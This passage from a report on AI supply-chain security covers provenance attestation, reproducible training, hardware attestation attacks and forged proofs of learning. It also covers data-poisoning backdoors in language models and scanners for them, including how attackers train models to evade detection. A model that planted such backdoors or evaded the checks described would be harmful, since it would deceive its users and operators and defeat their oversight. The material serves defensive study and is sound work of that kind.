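| Authenticity | Did the vendor release them? | Signature | The vendor's control of its key and its build system |
| Lineage | Did this base model, this mail archive and this script produce the fine-tuned model? | Bill of materials and build attestation | Whoever signed the attestation |
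| Completeness | Did anything else influence the model? | No standard tool | The developer's word |

Attackers who compromise a vendor's build system can put valid signatures on malicious code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) illustrates this with LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. In early 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM's automated build system and published a release that stole passwords and keys.

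*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks such evidence before a model enters a trusted environment. The developer records the data, code, settings and hardware used in training, signs the record, and ties it to the hash of the finished model so that nobody can attach it to a different file. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and logs the reasons. If the email agent's base model came unsigned from a public site, in a file format that can run code when loaded, the gate would quarantine it and list what was missing. In February 2024, researchers reported that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

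A gate of this kind can enforce rules about formats and signatures, but Tan and colleagues concede that it cannot reliably detect a backdoor in the weights. They have not yet measured how well it works. Much of the evidence it needs does not exist. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study that found provenance information on Hugging Face was widely incomplete and rarely signed.

The list of components can also be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running an AI system. These projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, which bring the total to at least 11,508, depending on how one counts the overlap. For each line of code in the chosen projects, nearly four more come from packages that nobody at the company selected.

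Models also have more complicated ancestries than most programs. A model can descend from several others, because developers can merge models or train a small one to imitate a larger one. Cesarano and Monperrus say that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent such ancestries properly, and that bills of materials describe single items without connecting them. In December 2023, for example, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset behind many image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could produce a full list of them because no software linked the dataset to those models.

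### Why rebuilding usually fails

Reproducible builds are a strong check on the lineage of ordinary software. An independent party compiles the published source code in the same environment and compares the hash of the result with that of the released program. If the hashes match, the released program came from that source code, and nobody has to trust the vendor's build system.

Repeating a model's training and comparing the hashes of the results usually fails as a check because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware and its scheduling. Training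 repeats such sums over many steps, each starting from the rounded results of the last, so two runs of the same recipe end with different weights even without tampering. A mismatch between their hashes is therefore no evidence of tampering.

Cesarano and Monperrus went too far in April 2026 when they called training "inherently non-reproducible". *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (June 2026) describes exact reproducibility as a tractable engineering problem. Its evidence includes work on running models, in which engineers obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the open model Qwen3-8B. Making the outputs identical initially reduced speed by about 61.5 per cent, and later work brought the loss down to about 34 per cent.

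In September the company Gensyn showed that the pretraining of a small language model can be reproduced exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where the same machine produces the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine produce results identical to the last bit. They fixed the order of every sum and of the data, as well as the source of random numbers, and trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 graphics processors in about a month. Anyone can now repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash. If auditors replay every step from the start and all the hashes match, they have established both the model's lineage and the completeness of the declared data, because undeclared data would have changed the weights.

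One auditor cannot replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check different steps. If one of the run's 80,957 steps were false, an auditor who replayed 1,000 at random would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding it. Full assurance would require honest auditors to check every step.

Reproducible training also takes much more computing time, which Donaghy and colleagues put at about five times that of optimised training with PyTorch, the standard software. That figure excludes the hashing of every step. With hashing included, their speed measurements imply a factor of nearly seven. Partly for this reason, they trained on a tenth as much data as a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on benchmarks. Few developers of much larger models are likely to accept such a penalty voluntarily.

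Determinism on a single type of machine has less overhead. *DASH* (2026) reports that industry increasingly uses it, although it can lower training speed by up to 37.9 per cent. The company could therefore run its own fine-tuning twice on the same hardware and software and expect identical files, but it could not repeat the vendor's much larger training run.

### Recomputing some steps and attesting the rest

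Where nobody can reproduce the training, Cesarano and Monperrus recommend dividing the process. An auditor can check the deterministic steps by repeating them and comparing hashes. The training step instead needs a signed attestation that a specified procedure took place under controlled conditions.

For the email agent, the company would hash the exported archive and the result of each preparation step, such as removing duplicates and splitting the text into tokens. An auditor who repeats those steps should get the same hashes. An attestation of the fine-tuning would list the hashes of the base model, the prepared data, the script and the resulting weights. If the company then compresses the weights so the model runs faster, the auditor can repeat that step too. If an intruder changed the data during preparation, the hashes would not match, so the auditor can concentrate on the original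 archive, the base model and the few hours of fine-tuning.

This method reduces what the company must take on trust, but whoever signs the attestation for the training step becomes the obvious target. An attacker who controls the training machines could add poisoned data and still obtain a valid attestation. Cesarano and Monperrus say that in-toto and SLSA move the problem in this way without solving it.

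### Letting the hardware sign

One response is to have the processor sign the attestation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area for running a program, and the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter the program's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The signature can be traced to a key from the chip's manufacturer, so a remote customer can check what is running without trusting the machine's operator.

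Hardware attestation could help vendors that have to prove something about confidential data. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules such as the EU's AI Act set requirements for training procedures and data provenance, but a vendor may not want to show its data to the customer or the regulator. The paper's system runs an operation such as fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. It measures the inputs before the operation and the outputs after it, and the hardware signs all the measurements together. A customer can then compare them with reference values from a trusted authority.

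Large datasets complicate this, because they do not fit into protected memory and training software reads them from an ordinary disk in random order. An attacker could change a record on the disk after it is measured but before it is used. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore measure each record as the program reads it, and combine the measurements with a hash that gives the same result in any order. They report less than 11 per cent overhead for common operations. If the attested program reads nothing except the measured inputs, the record of inputs for that operation is also complete. That record does not cover the history of the base model, which enters as a single file with a hash.

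All of this depends on the chips' signing keys staying secret. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases from fully updated machines that counted as trusted. With those keys they could also pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection. Someone with such a key could sign a statement about a training run that never took place in a TEE.

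Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a fix requires changing the processor's memory encryption, and notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. Guarding the machines helps against outsiders, but when a customer wants to check a vendor's claims about training, the suspected attacker is the vendor, which may own the machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, so their guarantee is strongest when a third party, such as a cloud provider, runs the hardware and would have to conspire with the vendor.

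Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. A buyer should therefore ask which processor signed an attestation, who controlled that processor, and whether researchers have since broken that processor model. Hardware attestation also does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

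### Proofs that a training run took place

Other researchers have tried to verify training without special hardware. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly so that a developer could show that it had trained a model and not stolen it. The protocol has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every k steps, and records which data it used in between.
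2. The verifier takes a saved checkpoint Wₜ and repeats the next k steps with the recorded data, which gives W′ₜ₊ₖ.
3. The verifier accepts the segment if the distance between this result and the developer's own checkpoint Wₜ₊ₖ is less than a threshold δ.
4. To save computing power, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data.

The threshold is necessary because honest repetitions differ slightly. It must be larger than these differences but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. The protocol is supposed to make a false proof take at least as much computation as training the model, so that someone who has stolen the weights gains nothing by forging one.

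Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could make valid proofs with much less computation than training requires. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), some of whom, including Jia, designed the protocol, disputed the details in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They could not reproduce one of the 2021 attacks, and found that another worked only when the verifier allowed long intervals and a loose threshold. But their own attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation that the earlier ones did.

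Their attacks exploit two compromises that make the protocol practical: it tolerates some noise, and it checks only some of the training steps. A forger can keep false steps within the tolerance and, because the selection rule is known, influence which steps the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust version requires a better theory of how training behaves. Exact reproducibility would remove the need for a tolerance, which is a good argument for Gensyn's approach despite its overhead.

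Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address the harder problem of proof-of-training-data, in which a developer must prove which data produced a model. The proof must hold even if the developer is willing to use a great deal of computing power to fake it. The developer first hashes all its data and uses the result, with a short number it chooses, to set the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would give a completely different order, which prevents the developer from inventing a dataset afterwards to fit the finished model.

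After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the saved checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the order and then tests for memorisation. Language models fit the text they have just seen unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. For a text d and weights W, the test computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing d. If it does not, the developer probably made up the checkpoint or skipped the data. The verifier can run this test on 1 per cent of the data, at a total cost of about 1.3 per cent of the original training. It also looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and retrains the suspicious segments, which costs extra.

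In experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the memorisation test exposed transcripts that joined two training runs or contained invented checkpoints. The test could not detect extra data, because the verifier cannot test texts it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent of computer code, to one segment, the weights changed enough to notice, and retraining the segment confirmed it.

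A smaller addition might leave no such sign, and the verifier would then have to choose at random which segments to retrain. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If the developer had altered nine of them, retraining two would have a 76 per cent chance of including an altered one. With only one altered segment, the chance would be 11 per cent. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect small additions or the backdoors these might insert. This is a serious limit, because Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough for a backdoor. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance.

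Cryptography could in principle prove the whole training run without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for models of the usual design, and instead proves facts about the finished model. The developer must fix the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, and then proves how the model performs on them without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations covered by the method took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The developer cannot fake the resulting test score, but many different training histories could have produced the same behaviour on those texts.

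### What an outsider can prove

All these methods need the developer's cooperation. Suppose the company suspects that the vendor has secretly trained a new model on the mail that passes through the agent. The vendor denies it and will not open its records. The company then has only the model's behaviour as evidence.

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Typically, the company would measure the model's loss on one of its own contracts and treat a very low loss as evidence of training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this cannot normally convince a third party such as a judge. The judge needs to know the false positive rate, meaning how often the test would accuse a vendor that had not used the contract. In their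 notation,

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], for models f trained without x.

Here x is the contract, T is the measured quantity, such as the loss, and S is the range of values that leads to an accusation. To estimate this rate, someone would have to retrain the vendor's model many times on the same data without the contract. Nobody outside the vendor knows the rest of the data, and the training would cost too much.

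One substitute researchers have tried is to measure the model's loss on texts written after the vendor collected its data, which cannot have been in the training set. But newer texts mention newer events, which may be enough to raise the loss. Another is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with this through a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list. A model not trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him.

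A randomly chosen marker avoids these problems. Before sending a document through the agent, the company draws up a list of 1,000 equally plausible reference numbers, picks one at random, and puts it in the document. Later it measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 and ranks them. If the vendor did not train on the document, the model has no connection with the random choice, and the number that the company picked is as likely to have any rank as any other. The chance that it comes first is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the company makes an accusation when its marker is among the top k of a set X of candidates,

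FPR ≤ k / |X|.

No comparison model is necessary, because the randomness comes from the company's choice of marker, not from the training. The bound holds only if that choice was random and the marker did not reach the model by another route, such as a customer quoting the reference number on a public website. A judge would also want evidence that the company chose the marker before it tested the model, such as a signed record deposited with a notary. The company must also report every test, because if it tries ten markers and announces only the best result, the chance of a false accusation rises to about 1 per cent.

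Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. The owner of a text can watermark it with a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, then look for traces of that pattern in the model's output. The owner can also show that the model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

All three methods can prove that a vendor used a text, but not that it didn't. If the marker gets an ordinary rank, the vendor may still have used the text but removed the marker while cleaning the data, or the model may not have memorised the marker. An outsider can therefore refute a vendor's claim of completeness with one good marker, but cannot confirm the claim with any number of markers.

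### Counting records

A company can track its progress on provenance with several metrics. Each measures how much the company has recorded, so it can score well on any of them even when the records are false or the recorded material is harmful.

| Metric | What a good value shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data with a signed source record | Most of the data has a record that someone vouches for | A correct record may belong to a poisoned message |
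| Share of components pinned to an exact version | Few parts of the system can change unnoticed | The company may have pinned a compromised version |
| Time to trace an output to its inputs | Staff can find the records quickly | Staff may quickly find a false record |

Suppose the archive holds two million messages and the mail server has signed a record of the sender and date for 98 per cent of them. The other 40,000 have no record, and an attacker who needs only a few messages could hide them there. The signed records also cover mail from strangers, and a correct record does not make such mail safe to train on.

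The share of pinned components depends on what the company counts. It could pin every package that its projects name directly, report 100 per cent, and leave thousands of indirectly included packages unpinned. It also needs to pin combinations of components, because a fine-tuned add-on works properly only with the exact base model it was made for. If the company rents its model over the internet, it may not be able to pin the model at all. Cesarano and Monperrus note that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent within three months, and customers had no earlier version to return to.

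Tracing time is best measured in a drill. Staff start from a wrongly forwarded contract and time how long it takes to identify the model version, instructions, filter settings and documents that the agent used. This requires the system to attach identifiers for all of these to every response. Mainstream software for running models does not do this, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Even a perfect trace only lists the inputs, so it cannot show which of two million training messages made the agent forward the contract.

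Tan and colleagues define coverage for their proposed gate as the share of steps in a set of attack scenarios that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score very well on this metric, so they also plan to count false alarms on harmless files.

To learn whether its records are true, the company has to check some of them against an independent source, such as the senders' own copies of the messages. If 300 randomly chosen records are all correct, the share of false ones is probably below 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for 300 failed attacks. In an archive of two million messages, almost 20,000 records could still be false.

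## Can tests reveal poisoned data or a hidden backdoor?

Even if all the company's records are correct, a stranger may have written some of the messages in the archive to influence the agent the company later trained on them. The worst result would be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The agent might handle mail well for a year, then forward the salary list when a message contains a certain phrase. As Tan and colleagues concede, checks of signatures and records cannot rule this out, so someone has to inspect the data or test the model.

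### 250 documents

Poisoned data is harder to find by inspection when an attacker needs less of it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

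The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Fine-tuning, which is closer to the email agent's case, followed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

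Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent issues an attacker's command. They poisoned the first stage of training and kept the later stages clean. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

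Those rates are for a trigger that can occur in a user's ordinary request. With a rare trigger that the attacker has to insert, the larger model's rate was 10.5 per cent, and in a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents it was 1.4 per cent. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every backdoor. Souly and colleagues showed that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on the model's size, but it probably depends on the behaviour.

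Researchers disagree about whether larger models retain more of the effects of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured a general preference for one answer over another. After later training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. A possible explanation is that clean training often contradicts a general preference but never includes a secret trigger, so it leaves the triggered behaviour intact. None of these experiments used a model as large as today's leading ones.

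### Percentages and samples

A limit on the share of malicious documents in a dataset can still allow enough of them to plant a backdoor. A developer who promises a share of at most 0.001 per cent in a billion documents is allowing 10,000 malicious ones, 40 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. To exclude 250 documents, the developer would have to set the limit below 0.000025 per cent and lower it whenever the dataset grew.

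Percentages do work for measuring general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a known share ε of corrupted material. They found that the loss of quality roughly follows

Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts clean text, and C and a depend on the model and its training. A buyer who worries about rubbish in the data can therefore ask for a percentage, while one who worries about an opponent needs a count.

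Inspecting a sample is unlikely to find so few documents. Suppose 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, and inspectors read a random million and recognise every poisoned one they see. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 22 per cent.

To raise it to 95 per cent, they would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person roughly 100 years of full-time work. If they recognised only half of the poisoned documents they read, they would have to read twice as many documents.

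A program can check all billion documents. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag about a million harmless ones, but the developer could delete everything it flagged and lose very little. The share of poisoned documents the filter catches matters more. If it catches 90 per cent, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set has to plant about 2,500. This catch rate is a useful metric, though it may not hold for an attacker who practises against a similar filter. Hu and colleagues also warn that their poisoned documents contained little for filters to look for.

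Sampling is more useful for the company's archive, which has only two million messages. If 250 of them are poisoned, a random sample of 20,000 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. With 50 poisoned messages, the chance falls to 39 per cent. In either case, an inspector still has to recognise the message as poisoned. The company could also use its provenance records to limit how many messages from any one outside sender go into fine-tuning, so that an attacker would need many addresses.

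### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Ordinary tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows some 6 × 10^18 four-token triggers.

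For some models, no practical test can work at all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm delivers a backdoored program h′ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application so that the program gives the answer the firm wants. Let h be an honestly trained program and T any efficient test that returns 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

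|Pr[T(h′) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length as the key gets longer. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate. Since the two are practically equal, the test is no better than guessing.

The proof has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs to the program and see its outputs. Against such a tester, the firm can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored program and the original differ.

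A white-box tester also sees the weights and the training data. The 2022 paper's proof that a backdoor can be undetectable to such a tester covers only two simple kinds of network, not the networks behind today's language models. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Later proofs cover some larger image models, according to a summary in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). One of these proofs, for a class of deep networks, holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

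These theorems show that such backdoors can exist, but not how common they are. They also assume a dishonest trainer. In the white-box version, the firm trains on the correct data with the correct method and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers and verifying the training, which it could do if the training were exactly reproducible. But this suits a buyer who knows how to train a model and only rents the computers, unlike the company with the email agent, which bought a finished model.

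The stranger who sends poisoned mail has much less control over the model than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers. If the attacker can teach the model the trigger rule with m labelled examples, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

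The examples are hard to get. A company that has already suffered several attacks may have some, but one that only suspects a backdoor has none. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it, even if the backdoor is undetectable and the buyer has no access to the weights. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone calculate the answer to one question from the answers to random ones.

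Multiplication by a fixed number is a simple example. Let f(x) be the correct answer, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Then

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r. The buyer picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts. Each question on its own is random, so the model never sees the x that the attacker chose. If the model is right on 99 per cent of random questions, the result is right at least 98 per cent of the time, whatever trigger x contains.

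This defence works because the correct answers follow a rule. Nobody knows a similar rule for email. The right way to handle a message from the accountant does not follow from the right way to handle two random messages, so the company cannot use this defence for its agent's main job.

According to the 2022 paper, adding random noise to the input, much as in the guarantee for images, can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are. But an attacker who knows what noise to expect can make larger changes. The paper also shows that some backdoors survive further training.

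Removal works better in experiments with known triggers. *BackFlush* (2026) reports reducing attack success rates from 95–99 per cent to under 1 per cent for several kinds of planted trigger. The researchers could measure the improvement because they knew the triggers. A company that applied the same method to a purchased model would have no known trigger to test, so it could not tell whether the method had removed anything. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the American intelligence agencies, describes complete removal as an unsolved problem.

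### What current scanners find

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors in language models when both the trigger and the planted behaviour are unknown. The scanner relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the text that poisoned them. It gets a model to reproduce memorised text and collects fragments that recur. It then adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger, such as a sudden loss of variety in the answers. If a fragment changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

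The scanner found 36 of 41 planted backdoors in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. All 41 backdoors had the same trigger and produced the same fixed sentence. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner found five of six backdoors.

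Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions, and looks for a token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. It does this without running the suspect model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new input and watches for triggered behaviour. This requires only a conversation with the model, so a company could use the method on a model it rents.

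| Scanner | What the tester needs | Planted backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | Model weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Weights, original model, clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction, 2 of 6 before |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Conversation only | Triggers in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds on clean models |

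The last row's low false alarm rate is misleading because it applies to a single round. If rounds were independent, running 200 of them would give a 99 per cent chance of finding a trigger in a backdoored model, but also a 29 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on a clean one.

Other tools check inputs for triggers while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for a simple backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that the detector has about a 99 per cent chance of ranking a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. But if one message in a million contains a trigger and the alarm goes off for 1 per cent of normal messages, staff will get about 10,000 false alarms for each real trigger.

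### From planted backdoors to unknown ones

A scanner's success on planted backdoors doesn't give its detection rate for the backdoors a buyer might meet. That rate is an average over all kinds of backdoor,

D = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …,

where dₖ is the scanner's detection rate for kind k, and qₖ is the share of real backdoors that are of that kind. Researchers can measure d for the kinds they plant. Nobody knows the values of q, because any collection of real backdoors leaves out the ones that nobody has found.

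The values of d vary widely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than a phrase, in this case a user's obsession with a fictional series. The researchers tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner by having the model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted behaviour, they could reconstruct triggers of this kind for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

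Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other types. Published detection rates don't carry over even from one set of planted backdoors to another. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models, both scanners did worse than their developers had reported.

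Attackers can also choose a kind of backdoor that the scanner misses. Khilar tested this by training models to hide their backdoors from the statistic the method uses. The method then found none of the eight backdoors, which worked as well as before. If a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors triggered by fixed phrases and none of those triggered by meaning, D is 44 per cent when attackers use both kinds equally often. D falls to zero if all attackers learn this from the scanner's documentation and use only backdoors triggered by meaning.

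How much a clean scan should reassure the company depends on the scanner's detection rate, which is uncertain. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its base model has a backdoor, and the scanner never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.12 per cent if the scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors, but leaves it at 1 per cent if the scanner detects none. The company could test the scanner by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of its model, but this would measure the detection rate for only that kind of backdoor.

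An alarm can be ambiguous too. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted. A scanner that flags one has detected a real weakness, but not evidence of sabotage. The difference matters more when the company decides whether to blame the vendor than when it decides whether to use the model.

Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions before they take effect is more practical than relying on clean data. Information-flow rules like those in FIDES do this, and the company can test them without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

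## What do operating records, security levels and audits show?

Once the email agent is running, it produces evidence that no test of a copy can supply. Staff can record how long they took to notice an attack and to repair the damage, how many of their alarms were false, what share of the agent's actions was logged, and how many incidents they reported. These figures are easy to collect but leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

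### Detection times and logs

Suppose thieves copied a company's mailboxes ten times last year. Staff detected eight of the thefts, after an average of two days, and missed the other two. The company would report a mean time to detect of two days. If better logging then revealed a ninth theft 300 days after it happened, the mean would rise to 35 days, even though the company had improved at detection. The missing cases are probably the most serious, since RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of state agencies, go undiscovered for years. A median, with a separate list of old cases, is harder to misread than a mean.

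Time to repair depends on what counts as repaired. Staff might cut off the agent's access ten minutes after an alarm, yet still be unsure a month later whether a reworded version of the attack would work. It therefore makes sense to report the time to containment separately from the time to a tested repair. A company can measure the time to containment in a drill.

The share of activity logged can also mislead. If 99 per cent of the agent's actions reach the log and the missing ones are random, an attack that takes several actions will almost certainly leave a trace. But if the missing 1 per cent is everything the agent does in the calendar, an attacker can leak files through calendar entries without leaving a trace in the log. The total also omits any actions the company doesn't know about.

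### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests. It will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If b is the share of requests that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

TPR · b / (TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b)),

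where TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates. Here b is only 0.00001, so the false positives swamp the true ones. Catching every attack would add just one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of its present value.

Whether 10,000 false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. Staff who spend three minutes on each will need about 500 hours, and tired reviewers will dismiss some real attacks. If they recognise only 70 per cent of the real attacks among the alarms, the whole process catches 69 per cent of attacks, which is fewer than the detector alone flags. But if the service asks the user to confirm a flagged request instead, it interrupts one harmless request in a thousand, which many companies would accept.

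If a second detector has the same error rates and checks only the flagged requests, about 98 real attacks and 10 harmless requests will remain flagged. More will remain flagged if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

### What an incident count includes

The number of reported incidents mixes the attackers' activity with the company's own alertness and honesty. Roughly,

reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share detected × share reported.

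Suppose two vendors each face 1,000 attempted attacks in a year. Attacks on the first vendor succeed 1 per cent of the time, and it detects 80 per cent of the successes and reports all it detects, which makes eight incidents. Attacks on the second succeed 4 per cent of the time, but it detects only 20 per cent of the successes and reports half of those, which makes four. The second vendor appears twice as secure even though attacks on it succeed four times as often. Similarly, a rise in reported incidents after a new reporting law may be due only to the law.

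Staff can estimate the share of attacks they detect by sending harmless test attacks through the live system without warning the people who monitor the alarms. If they send 50 and the monitoring staff catch 45, the detection rate for attacks of this kind is about 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 79 to 96. If the monitoring staff also caught 18 real attacks of the same kind that year, there were probably about 20 real attacks in total. The estimate does not apply to attacks that nobody thought to imitate. Tests of scanners on planted backdoors have the same limit.

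### Levels named after attackers

Operating records cover past attackers, but a developer that guards valuable weights also wants to know whether its defences would stop a stronger attacker who has not yet tried. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for this purpose. Each level is defined by a class of attacker and has a list of controls describing a benchmark system that should stop that class. Each list includes all the controls from the levels below.

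| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the controls added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and wholly untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
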